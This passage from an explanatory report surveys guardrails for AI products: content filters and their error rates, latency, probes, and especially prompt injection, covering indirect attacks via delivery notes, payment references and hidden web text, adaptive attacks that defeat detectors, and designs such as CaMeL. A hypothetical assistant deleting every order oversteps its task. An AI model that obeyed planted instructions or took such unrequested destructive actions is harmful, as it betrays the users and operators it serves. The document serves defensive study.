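| Built-in probe, then large filter | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues compare the last figure with the 0.38% refusal rate from 2025. But their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the redesigns account for little of that fall. The clearest benefit of the redesigns is a lower computing cost.

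The 0.050% refusal rate comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. Even if every refusal was a mistake, the filter would wrongly refuse at most about 500 of 1,000,000 messages, compared with 19,980 in the example above. The rate is probably low partly because few people write anything that resembles a request for nerve gas, whereas a filter for insults or bad financial advice has many more borderline cases. Paid testers got some harmful material past every version they attacked, although in about 1,700 hours they found only one serious weakness in the newest version.

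### Filters that read a written policy

The shop has no such specialists and no constitution, so it might prefer to write its rules in a page of English and have a model apply them. OpenAI released two models for this purpose in October 2025, called gpt-oss-safeguard. They receive a policy and a text, reason step by step about whether the text breaks the policy, and return a label with the reasoning.

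OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports how often the models labelled a text correctly under several policies at once. The larger model did so for 46.3% of texts and the smaller for 43.6%. GPT-5, a much larger general model, scored 43.2% in its reasoning mode, and OpenAI's internal policy-reading model scored 52.2%. The measure is strict because one wrong label makes the whole answer count as wrong. A model that judged each of seven unrelated policies correctly 90% of the time would score 48%. Still, a company with a long rulebook would want every rule applied correctly, and these models often failed to do that.

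The models did better when they had only one policy to apply. The larger model's F1 was 82.9% on OpenAI's 2022 data and 79.3% on ToxicChat. The general model that OpenAI trained it from scored 80.4% and 76.7%, so the special training added about 2.5 points on each.

OpenAI also found that a conventional filter can do better than policy-reading models if its developer has tens of thousands of well-labelled examples. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends these models to developers who lack such examples, deal with subtle questions, or care more about label quality than delay.

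The shop may care more about keeping its assistant on the subject of orders and returns than about hate speech. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Uber uses for this purpose on the inputs and outputs of its customer-facing agents. The policy is mainly a list of what each agent is for. Uber has a language model draft it from the agent's code and product documents. The filter then runs in shadow mode, judging real traffic without blocking anything, and the developers add missing legitimate requests to the policy.

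Pal and colleagues built a test of 2,180 messages for four imaginary assistants, which handled office work, Slack, banking and travel. Many of the out-of-scope messages were sensible requests meant for a different assistant. Excluding messages that mixed proper and improper requests, their results varied greatly with the form of the policy.

| What the filter received | Out-of-scope messages caught | Attacks caught | False alarm rate |
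|---|---|---|---|
| A general description of the assistant | 57.3% | 92.6% | 3.7% |
| A list of permitted requests | 83.3% | 96.8% | 3.7% |
| The same list after one revision | 93.5% | 97.0% | 3.6% |
| A list of forbidden requests only | 14.5% | 87.2% | 8.7% |

A list of forbidden requests works badly because nobody can list everything a travel assistant is not for. For the same reason, the shop would do better to list the requests it allows (order lookups, returns and delivery questions) than those it forbids (poems, homework and legal advice).

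Pal and colleagues also report the filter's error rates in production. It blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate messages and allows fewer than 2% of the messages it should block. No maker of a 2023 filter published production error rates at launch.

A count of blocked messages doesn't show how many the filter should have blocked, so Uber has a stronger model judge a sample of conversations without seeing the filter's decisions. People then decide the cases where the filter and the model disagree, and check some where they agree, since both can be wrong.

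Uber's choice of model shows that reducing false alarms can mean missing more attacks. The smallest candidate, with 3 billion parameters, approved only 49% of the most frequent legitimate requests in a trial on one agent. The model Uber chose approved all of them but let through 15% of general attack messages, compared with 7% to 12% for the other candidates. That 15% is hard to reconcile with the production figure of under 2%, unless the attacks in real traffic are much easier to detect or make up a small part of what the filter has to stop.

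### Filters on sale, side by side

Most companies will buy or download a filter, and the maker's own test is a poor basis for choosing one. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) compared five commercial filters with general language models given only a simple instruction to classify the text. The general models did better across a wide range of tasks, and none of the five filters performed well enough to justify using it where the stakes are high.

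A year later, a larger comparison changed part of that conclusion. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers, including Llama Guard 4, Lakera Guard and general models such as GPT-5.4. The best specialised filters now matched the best general models at recognising harmful requests and answers. Both caught 93% to 96%, with similarly low false alarm rates, and the typical specialised filter was about five times as fast. General models were still better at recognising jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get it past a model's safety training. The best detectors of prompt injection were specialised.

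Price can determine the choice of filter. Waibl and colleagues compare two imaginary filters, one that catches 95% at a dollar per call and one that catches 90% at a tenth of a cent. For the shop's 10,000 daily messages, the first would cost $10,000 a day and the second $10. Waibl and colleagues left out Anthropic's weapons filters because model providers normally run such systems around their own models and do not sell them separately.

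The false alarm rates in this comparison are probably lower than a buyer would see. Waibl and colleagues excluded borderline cases from the set of requests, which contained 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless ones. A filter that wrongly flagged none of the 300 harmless requests could still flag about 1% of harmless messages in use, or nearly 10,000 in the example with 1,000,000 messages.

Filters differ most on borderline cases. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) tests harmless legal questions, such as whether posting radical slogans abroad is a crime under a particular article of Chinese law. A filter without special training wrongly flagged 85 of 238 such questions (35.7%), apparently because of their alarming words. After Chen trained it on similar questions, it flagged only one. The training also reduced the filter's accuracy on a broader safety test from 60.3% to 56.8%, until Chen mixed general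 examples back in.

*Poly-Guard* (2025) found comparable problems in finance. On material based on the rules of FINRA, which regulates American brokers, Llama Guard 2 wrongly flagged an average of 75% of the harmless items across the risk categories, and Llama Guard 4 flagged 38%. The original Llama Guard and Microsoft's Azure service flagged none of them. A filter that flagged nothing at all on such material would also have no false alarms, so this result alone does not show that either filter understands finance.

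*Safety-Flag* (2026) found this trade-off between false alarms and missed harm among filters generally. On its tests, general language models averaged a false alarm rate of 32.9%. All four specialised filters had lower rates, but they could miss more harm outside the categories they were built for. One general model with few false alarms missed a statement, containing no slur, that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools.

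*SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) illustrates the trade-off between blocking harmful prompts and letting harmless ones through. It tested a small language model on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts under three arrangements. The paper's own system blocked 88% of the harmful prompts but also 10.5% of the harmless ones. NeMo Guardrails blocked no harmless prompts but only 52% of the harmful ones. Without any added control, the model refused 69% of the harmful prompts and 1.5% of the harmless ones. Oddly, the model stopped more harmful prompts alone than with NeMo Guardrails, which may reflect this configuration more than the toolkit.

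### Checking before, beside and after the model

The customer may not notice any delay from an input filter that runs at the same time as the main model, as long as it finishes before the first words of the answer are ready. A filter that runs before the model or checks the finished answer adds its full running time to the wait.

An early check can also save time, because a blocked message needs no answer. Zhou and colleagues sent 400 harmful prompts through their system and measured an average of 297 milliseconds per request. Without the input check, the average rose to 4,008 milliseconds, because many more prompts went through generation and the later checks. The shop would save little time this way, because nearly all its messages are harmless and go through every stage.

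When a company uses several filters, running them at once reduces the delay to that of the slowest. Three checks of 20, 40 and 90 milliseconds take 150 milliseconds in sequence but only 90 in parallel. The threefold delay of NVIDIA's 2023 toolkit came from running its calls in sequence. Radwan and Deschamps, in *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*, describe a Cloudflare product that runs Llama Guard 3 and a detector of personal data in parallel. If a check has not finished within two seconds, the product decides using the checks that have. This protects the customer from long waits, but a harmful message can get through because a filter was slow.

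How a filter produces its result can matter more than where it runs. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared a filter that writes out its reasoning with one that returns only a label. The reasoning filter produced about 238 tokens per result and took about 10 seconds. The label-only filter took 68 milliseconds and classified answers more accurately.

Pal and colleagues kept Uber's filter fast by having it produce only one token, "allow" or "block". About 93% of its input is the same for every request, so the software processes that part once and reuses the result. In a load test on one AI chip, the median call took 19 to 25 milliseconds, depending on the number of requests, while 90% of calls finished within about 60 milliseconds and 99% within 77 to 104. These figures exclude network delay, and each exchange needs two calls, one for the message and one for the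 answer. Uber rejects the 2.1% of prompts that exceed its length limit without classifying them. It also tried commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic as filters, but sending requests to another company's servers added too much delay for them to answer reliably within 100 milliseconds.

When a filter takes seconds to judge an answer, a company can let the user start reading and step in later. OpenAI sometimes does this with its internal policy-reading model. This works better for a chat answer, which the company can cut short, than for a refund.

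### Small filters in front of large ones

A company can also screen everything with a filter that uses little compute and send only the doubtful cases to one that uses more. Because the first filter doesn't block anything by itself, the company can set its threshold low and accept frequent false alarms.

When a small filter screens every exchange and passes some on to a large one, the average compute per exchange is the small filter's compute plus the large filter's compute times the share passed on. In Anthropic's two-filter design, the small filter used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed on about 10% of exchanges, so the average was about 0.43 times the compute of running the large filter on everything. The small filter accounted for about 77% of that average, so replacing it was the best way to save more.

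Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe. While a language model writes, it computes long lists of internal numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies these by fixed weights and adds up the results to get a score, so it needs no second model. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate filter takes 8 billion. With c close to zero and 5.5% of traffic going on to the large filter, the average computation is about 0.055, one eighth of the earlier figure, which matches the saving they report. For doubtful cases, the final score combines the probe and the large filter in nearly equal parts, because the two tend to make different mistakes.

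In 1,000,000 exchanges, the probe would send about 55,000 to the large filter, and the system would refuse about 500. The system unavoidably misses any harmful exchange that the probe lets through, because the large filter never receives it. The shop also couldn't build this system itself if it rents its model, since a probe needs the model's activations. Chen gives this as the reason for building filters that work separately from any particular model.

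Splitting a filter into stages does not always save time, as Chen's own filter shows. A simple classifier on an ordinary processor settles the cases where its confidence is at least 0.70 and sends the rest to a larger model on an AI chip. In a test of 130 queries, the simple classifier settled 123, and the average delay was 41.6 milliseconds. The larger model alone took 21.8 milliseconds in a separate measurement. Most of the staged filter's delay came from the first stage, which took about 39 milliseconds, so the benefit of staging was less work for the AI chip.

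Staging works only if the first filter is well calibrated, meaning that among cases to which it gives a probability of 80%, about 80% turn out as predicted. A badly calibrated first filter will decide cases it should have passed to the next stage. Chen measured the average gap between predicted and actual rates at 13.1 percentage points for a conventional word-counting classifier and 1.1 for the larger model after training.

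### Streamed answers

Most chat products stream their answers, showing the text as the model produces it. To check a complete answer, the product must hold back the text until the model finishes. At 50 tokens a second, the customer would wait 10 seconds to see any of a 500-token answer. If the software checks and releases the answer in 50-token pieces instead, the first piece appears after about one second.

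Harmful content can span two pieces, however. If one piece ends with the first half of another customer's card number and the next begins with the rest, neither contains anything that looks like a card number. A filter that rechecks the whole answer with each new piece would detect the number, but only after the first half was on the screen.

*SentGuard* (2026) checks answers sentence by sentence and gives formulas for the total delay. In these formulas, N is the number of tokens in the answer, v is the number of tokens the model writes per second, M is the number of sentences, and D is the time for one check. The average answer in its tests had 160 tokens in 16 sentences, and a check took 36 milliseconds. With those values, a speed of 50 tokens a second, and sentences of equal length, the formulas give the following times.

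| When the filter checks | Total time | Answer complete after | First sentence visible after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | N/v + D | 3.24 seconds | 3.24 seconds |
| After each sentence, while the model waits | N/v + M × D | 3.78 seconds | 0.24 seconds |
| After each sentence, while the model writes the next | N/v + (M − 1) × Δ + D | 3.24 seconds | 0.24 seconds |

Δ is the time by which the filter falls behind on each sentence. Here it is zero, because the model needs 200 milliseconds to write a sentence and the filter needs only 36 to check it. The filter would fall behind and delay the output if the model wrote more than about 280 tokens a second. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) points out that a streaming filter's speed matters only relative to the model's.

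Other filters check after every token. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) scores each token while the model produces the next, and takes 23.7 milliseconds per step when it handles 64 answers at once. A model that writes 50 tokens a second takes 20 milliseconds per token, so the filter would delay each token by 3.7 milliseconds and add almost two seconds to a 500-token answer. It would not delay a model that takes at least 23.7 milliseconds per token. In tests, the *ADTGuard* (2026) filter raised the time for a 512-token answer from 9.6 to 10.8 seconds, about 12%, and the wait for the first token from 104 to 127 milliseconds.

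A filter that checks each token must score an answer before it is complete. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained their output filter to predict from the beginning of an answer whether the whole would be harmful. The software stops the answer as soon as the score exceeds the threshold. This makes false alarms more likely, because one high score anywhere in a long answer is enough to stop it. To reduce false alarms, Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would not count as harm.

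Stopping an answer also depends on the software around the filter. During the first public test of Anthropic's filters, a bug in that software let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter flagged an answer. At 50 tokens a second, that is about two and a half seconds of text.

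## Why can prompt injection not simply be filtered out?

A filter for threats or insults detects a kind of content, but a prompt injection can be worded exactly like a legitimate request. For example, a sentence asking for a full refund on order 4417 is ordinary in the customer's message but an attack if a stranger has put it in the order's delivery note, where the assistant will read it. A filter cannot determine from the words alone who wrote them or whether that person may give the assistant instructions. Filters do catch some attacks, because many are cruder and contain telltale phrases.

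### From direct to indirect injection

In 2022, developers built software on GPT-3, an OpenAI model, by combining their own instructions with users' text in a single prompt. In September, Riley Goodside showed that text submitted for translation could make the model write something else instead. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, published a day later, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection", after SQL injection, an older attack on databases.

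Willison wanted OpenAI to offer separate inputs for instructions and data. A reader replied that one OpenAI model already had them but still followed instructions hidden in the data. By April 2023 Willison thought reliable separation was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the kind of model then in use.

Attacks on a live product came within days. On 15 September 2022 a recruitment company released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and strangers got it to publish its instructions and threaten the president. A day later, the programmer Willison admitted in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no reliable answer to prompt injection.

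The people attacking the bot wrote to it directly. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an attacker can instead place instructions where an application will later retrieve them, and called this indirect prompt injection. They demonstrated it on Bing's chat, which ran on GPT-4, on code-completion tools, and on applications they built themselves. The Bing sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser could read the open web page, and text on the page influenced the model even when it was invisible to the user.

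Greshake and colleagues also described how an attacker can email an assistant that reads the inbox, or trick a user into pasting text from a website into a chat. A short planted instruction can make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere, so a filter on the original document never receives the main part of the attack. Instructions can also be encoded, or hidden in images. The possible effects included theft of personal data, false summaries, and messages that spread from one email assistant to the next. Some applications at the time did not filter retrieved text, and the researchers concluded that effective protection was lacking.

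### The warnings of August 2023

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, published two posts about these risks on 30 August 2023. In *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, David C described a bank whose assistant answers customers' questions and carries out instructions about their money. An attacker sends a customer a transaction request with an instruction hidden in the payment reference. Later the customer asks whether she is spending more this month. The assistant reads her transactions, including the hidden instruction, and sends her money to the attacker.

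David C wrote that prompt injection might be inherent in language model technology and that there were "no surefire mitigations". He compared language models with beta software, which is still in testing. A company might try such a product but would probably not let it make transactions for customers. He advised designing the system so that its owner could accept the worst outcome the application's permissions allowed.

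In the other post, *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, Martin R also found "no failsafe security measures". The post mentioned a real product, MathGPT, which turned users' questions into code and ran it. A security researcher used this to get into the system that hosted the product and extract a secret key. Martin R suggested putting a rules-based system on top of the model to stop damaging actions. Some tools for this already existed, such as NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, which let developers write such rules and could restrict an application to approved outside services. However, it had no ready-made check on whether a particular refund was correct.

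### The argument of December 2025

Two years later the NCSC was more pessimistic and explained why in detail. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argued that the attack's name implies a dangerous comparison with SQL injection, because the comparison suggests that a similar fix will work.

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose the shop's website looks up orders by surname, and its code pastes whatever the visitor types into the middle of an SQL command. A visitor who types a piece of SQL instead of a surname can change what the command does. The cure is a parameterised query, in which the programmer writes the command in advance with a placeholder:

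```
select * from orders where surname = ?
```

The database parses the command before it receives the surname. It then fills the placeholder with whatever the visitor types, treating it as a value and never as a command. This protection does not depend on recognising attacks, so it works even against attacks nobody has thought of yet.

Databases can be protected against injection because they handle commands and data differently. A language model receives the shop's system prompt, the customer's message and the delivery note as one sequence of tokens, from which it predicts the next token. No part of that sequence can be reserved for text that the model must treat only as data. According to David C, detecting attacks, marking untrusted text and training models to favour real instructions are all attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not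 have it.

David C therefore prefers to treat prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone tricks a program into using permissions that they lack themselves. For example, a person who writes a delivery note is not allowed to issue refunds, but may be able to get one through the shop's assistant, which is. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making it check whose request it is carrying out. A language model cannot reliably make that check, which is why David C calls it "inherently confusable".

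On this view, no product can remove all the risk, but the owner can make attacks less likely and limit the damage. David C writes that if the remaining risk is too high, the task may be a bad use for a language model.

One design the post recommends reduces the model's permissions to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An assistant that had just read a stranger's delivery note could no longer issue refunds. This protection is simple and strong, but it would also block many legitimate refunds. According to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*, the design's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

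### How far the argument reaches

A model cannot be guaranteed to resist prompt injection, because nothing in the way it processes text forces it to treat a delivery note as data. But it can learn to ignore instructions in retrieved documents almost every time, just as it learns to answer in the customer's language without a software rule. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) argues that defences inside the model give no guarantee, but rejects the stronger claim that they always fail.

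The argument also does not apply to ordinary code. If the shop's refund function rejects any amount above the price of the order, no wording in a delivery note can change that, because the function does not interpret the note. David C recommends such safeguards, which limit what the system can do regardless of what the model has read.

Future models might have a real boundary between instructions and data. David C writes only about current models, and according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), whether anyone could build a model that provably separates instructions from data is an open research problem. The paper adds that even such a model would not be enough, because hostile data could still end up in a tool call without the agent following any outside instruction.

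For defences inside the model, then, what counts is how often they fail, and against what kind of attacker.

### Detectors

A detector is a filter trained to recognise prompt injection. Anthropic, for example, runs detectors it calls probes in many of its products. They inspect the result of each tool call before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like a planted instruction.

Detectors tend to flag innocent text that resembles an attack. For example, a detector might flag the message "please ignore my previous message, I found the receipt", although the customer who wrote it is only correcting herself. According to *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026), the makers of a detector called PIGuard released a collection of harmless prompts containing typical attack words to measure this problem.

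Missed attacks are the more serious weakness. Willison, quoted in Popular Science's *Cybersecurity experts are warning about a new type of AI attack*, says that "in security, 99% filtering is a failing grade", because attackers keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Blocking known phrases is even less effective because, as David C points out, attackers can rephrase an attack in endless ways.

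A detector that scores perfectly on one test can also do badly on another. Narisetty and colleagues cite Attention Tracker, which had a perfect score on standard benchmarks but missed 69% of the attacks in a different collection. When testers adapted only the separator characters in the attacks, it missed all of them. Some detectors are themselves language models, so an attacker can address instructions to them too. Willison's 2022 post included an example that told the detector to report that no attack had taken place.

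The broadest evidence comes from Nasr and colleagues, who in 2025 attacked twelve published defences with methods designed for each one. The original tests had used only attacks that predated each defence, and attackers' reported success rates were near zero for most of the defences. Narisetty and colleagues report that the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, including the detectors PromptGuard and Model Armor, and that human attackers reached a 100% success rate.

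### Marking text and ranking instructions

Developers can also leave retrieved text in the prompt and try to make the model treat it differently from instructions. The simplest method is to put tags around the delivery note and tell the model that everything between them is data. Another is to repeat the customer's request after the note, so that the real instruction comes last. A third is to vary the separators from one prompt to the next, which makes it harder for an attacker to imitate the end of the data.

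David C accepts that marking can make attacks harder. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for these defences, explains that filtering and marking both act on the surface of the text. They make it harder for a planted sentence to pass as a legitimate instruction, but an attacker can respond by writing a more convincing one. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, adapted attacks got past marking and repetition more than 95% of the time.

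Developers can also train the model itself to resist prompt injection. With an instruction hierarchy, they train it to rank the system prompt above the user's messages, and both above retrieved documents. When these conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranking text. A related method, SecAlign, trains a model to ignore any instruction in the part of the prompt reserved for data.

Early versions of this training were weak. According to Narisetty and colleagues, existing attacks succeeded against GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model with an instruction hierarchy, about 68% and 75% of the time on two test collections. SecAlign did well against fixed attacks, but an automated method that optimised its text against the model succeeded 88% of the time on one collection and 46% on another. That method needs access to the model's internal numbers, which someone attacking a hosted model would not have.

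Recent models resist prompt injection much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra withstood 99.99% of attempts to override higher-ranking instructions and 99.79% of indirect injections. The previous model withstood 96.23% of indirect injections. At Astra's rate, about two of every 1,000 planted notes it read would still succeed. OpenAI used an automated attacker called GPT-Red both to train the model and to test it, so the scores may overstate how well Astra resists unfamiliar attackers.

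### CaMeL on the support assistant

All the defences so far give the same model access to both the planted text and the refund tool, then try to make the model resist the text. A different approach is to keep the two apart. In the Dual LLM pattern, an early design that Willison published on 25 April 2023, one model would have the tools and another would read untrusted text. In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich turned the idea into a working system, CaMeL, which also tracks where each piece of data came from.

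Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant to refund the broken lamp in order 4417, and to have a courier collect it from the address in her delivery note. In CaMeL a planning model receives this request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the order or the note. It writes a short program, which in simplified form might look like this:

```
order   = look_up_order(4417)
address = read(order.delivery_note, "collection address")
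refund(order.id, order.lamp_price)
book_courier(order.id, address)
```

Ordinary software, called an interpreter, then runs the program line by line. At the second line it sends the note to a reading model, which has no tools and can only return text. The interpreter stores that text as the address.

Suppose an attacker has added to the note an instruction to refund $600. In an ordinary assistant, the instruction would enter the same prompt as the refund tool. In CaMeL, it reaches only the reading model. That model may follow it, but the most it can do is return something other than an address. The planning model wrote the line that issues the refund before the note was opened, and that line takes the amount from the shop's price record.

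The attacker could still plant a false address. The interpreter therefore labels every value with its origin and who may receive it, and checks these labels before each tool call. The shop's policy could require that refund amounts come from its own records, and that the customer confirm any address taken from a note. The $60 price would pass, but the interpreter would hold the courier booking until the customer had confirmed the address. The shop could also use the labels to prevent her address from being emailed to somebody else.

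*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) finds the same division between planning and reading in several other systems. The protection works like that of a parameterised query, because the structure of the task is set before the untrusted data arrives.

### What the separation costs

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated assistants. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) describes it as having 97 user tasks (16 in banking, 21 in Slack, 20 in travel and 40 in office work). AgentDojo places attacks in the data the assistant reads and checks whether the assistant carried out the planted action or leaked internal data. It also counts how many of the user's own tasks the assistant completes, because an assistant could avoid every attack by doing nothing.

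According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for the undefended system, and no injection attack of the kinds it is designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended system.

Tasks become difficult when the assistant has to read something to find out what to do. If a customer asks the shop to follow the return instructions in a manufacturer's leaflet, the planning model has to write its program without access to those instructions. Allowing the leaflet's text to determine which tools are used would solve this, but an attacker could then control the tools by writing a malicious leaflet. This restriction would probably rule out fewer tasks for a support assistant with a dozen fixed functions and predictable requests than for a general office assistant.

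Agents that operate a computer through its screen have this problem at nearly every step, because what they should click depends on what appears. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the planner writes a program in advance, with branches for different situations. The system completed 65% to 68% of 60 tasks in at least one of five attempts, depending on which of three models carried out the plans. Because the results varied so little, the quality of the plan seems to have been the main limit. Branches also allow a new attack, in which a manipulated screen steers the program into a branch that is permitted but wrong.

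The shop's program can have the same weakness. If it issues a refund when the note reports damage, an attacker can trigger the refund by writing a false damage report, without changing the amount. CaMeL's own developers demonstrated side channels, which leak information through the path a program takes rather than through the values it passes on.

The labels must also be correct. Someone at the shop must label prices as trusted and delivery notes as untrusted, although both arrive in the same order record. Narisetty and colleagues point out that one similar system treats data as trusted if its label is forgotten. Someone must also write the policy, and *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* observes that the guarantees of such designs hold only relative to an existing specification.

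CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, which suits employees better than a shop's customers. If a customer pastes a stranger's text into her request, any attack in that text is trusted too. A dishonest customer can ask for a $600 refund, and the planning model may write a program that pays it. The shop then depends on its refund rules to stop the payment. Adopting CaMeL would also mean rewriting the assistant, whereas some systems that only check tool calls can be placed in front of an existing one.

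Nobody has yet tested these outside defences as thoroughly as Nasr and colleagues tested the inside ones. Narisetty and colleagues tested one of them, Progent, which checks tool calls against written permission rules. On AgentDojo, with a small open model, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed with Progent in mind did no better, at 2.6%, but they tried only one such attack, written by hand. In *The Framing Gap* (2026), on another small model, CaMeL's separation stopped data leaks that neither SecAlign nor a separate input for untrusted text prevented.

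### How often attacks succeeded in 2026

Most companies will rely on whatever resistance to prompt injection their model's developer has built in. The figures developers publish for this resistance vary enormously with test conditions.

Anthropic and OpenAI both reported results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in attacking AI models. The benchmark contains about 1,800 attacks from those competitions, chosen because they worked on several models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a 1.0% chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, without protections specific to prompt injection. For tool use, the setting most like the shop's assistant, the chance was 0.0%. OpenAI reports an 8.5% chance within 15 attempts for Astra with safeguards on, compared with 27.0% for its previous model.

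These attacks were fixed in advance. Anthropic also had Gray Swan run an automated attacker that improves with practice. The table shows that attacker's results for Fable 5.1, along with those of a browser test that used attacks first developed against an older Claude model. The attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario in the first three rows and ten in the browser test.

| Setting | Successful attempts, no added safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success, without and with |
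|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 and 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 and 36 of 40 |
| Controlling a screen | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 and 2 of 14 |
| Web browser | 2.64% | 0% | 10 and 0 of 110 |

In the second row, Anthropic's probes stopped more than three quarters of the attempts that would have succeeded. But the attacker still got through at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, only two fewer than without the probes. A detector like this greatly reduces the chance that a single attempt succeeds, but it gives little protection against an attacker who can try 200 times.

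The coding figures partly measure a different model. In Fable 5.1, a filter passes dangerous cybersecurity requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and the stronger attacker succeeded only when Opus 4.8 answered. Customers get the same arrangement, so the figures are still relevant to them, but they provide little evidence about Fable 5.1 alone.

The attacker's skill can matter more than the model. On the same 40 scenarios, the older attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Claude Opus 5 with extended reasoning and no probes, while the stronger one succeeded in 90.93%. A low success rate in a developer's report may therefore only mean that the attacker was weak.

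Anthropic considers these tests harsher than real conditions because the automated attacker practised on the same scenarios used in the test. Real attackers usually don't know the system they are attacking, and repeated attempts may expose them. The shop is less protected than most, because anyone can order a lamp, write something in the delivery note and ask the assistant about the order to see what happens. Such attempts would leave traces, however, and David C advises companies to look for failed tool calls as an early sign of them.

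Repeated attempts also helped attackers against earlier models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported success rates of 4.7% for one strong attack, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last figure would have been about 99%, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others.

Resistance has improved, though unevenly. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a coding test, but when the model controlled a screen, they succeeded within 200 attempts 57.1% of the time, even with safeguards. Fable 5.1 did far better, with attacks succeeding in two of 14 scenarios, although the attackers in the two tests may have differed. Claude Mythos 5, which came between those models, was less effective at blocking injections with its safeguards than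 earlier versions, according to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

The best result in the table, zero successes in 1,100 attempts in the browser, came from combining two controls. The probes inspected what the model read, and a separate classifier blocked dangerous tool calls before they ran, so an attack had to get past both. However, the attacks had been written for another model, and the attackers had not had a chance to practise against the two controls together.

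## How can a product's decisions be checked before they take effect?

A filter that reads only text can miss a destructive action. Suppose an employee asks the shop's assistant to tidy up last year's test orders, and the model calls the delete function on every order from last year. The filter would find nothing objectionable in the request or the call. Whether the deletion is a mistake depends on which records it would remove and whether the shop has a copy, and the text contains neither fact.

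An action check therefore needs other information. According to Microsoft's *Securing MCP*, the check should determine whether this agent may use this tool, with these values, at this time.

Writing the rules into the system prompt is not enough. Microsoft tried 60 prompts, 45 of them hostile, on an agent protected only by written safety instructions. More than one in four of the hostile prompts succeeded.

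### A refund policy in four lines

The shop's policy for refunds could look like this:

```
refuse   if the order does not belong to the logged-in customer
refuse   if the order already has a refund
ask      a manager if the amount is over $100
allow    otherwise
```

The software checks the lines in order and stops at the first one that applies. It takes the refund function's name, the order number and the amount from the tool call, and looks up the order's owner and earlier refunds in the shop's records. The customer's identity has to come from her login, because she could give the model any name.

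Suppose that customer 208 has logged in, and the model makes three tool calls during the conversation.

| Tool call | What the records contain | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $60 on order 4417 | Her order, no earlier refund | Allow |
| Refund $240 on order 4390 | Her order, no earlier refund | Ask a manager |
| Refund $45 on order 4402 | Another customer's order | Refuse |

If the model then requested the $60 refund again, perhaps because the payment service replied slowly, the check would block the request, since order 4417 would already have a refund.

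The policy has at least two mistakes. It doesn't compare the refund with the price, so a $95 refund for the $60 lamp would go through. And under the one-refund rule, a customer who ordered a lamp and a chair could get a refund for the broken lamp, but not for the chair when it broke a week later. The shop could fix both mistakes by replacing that rule with a limit on the total refunded for each item.

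Better rules still wouldn't show whether the lamp arrived broken, because the shop's records contain its price and delivery date but not its condition. A customer who lies about it gets her $60. The policy only limits the loss, and a customer with ten orders could lie ten times. The check would also allow a refund to a customer who had asked for a replacement, unless the application recorded what she had agreed to and the policy required the action to match it.

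### Policy engines

The shop could program these rules into its refund function. A policy engine is separate software that holds the rules for many tools and applies them to each call before it runs.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule engine that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. Each rule specifies a tool, conditions on the values passed to it, and whether to allow or forbid matching calls. The engine applies forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. When it blocks a call, by default it sends the agent an explanation so it can try something else.

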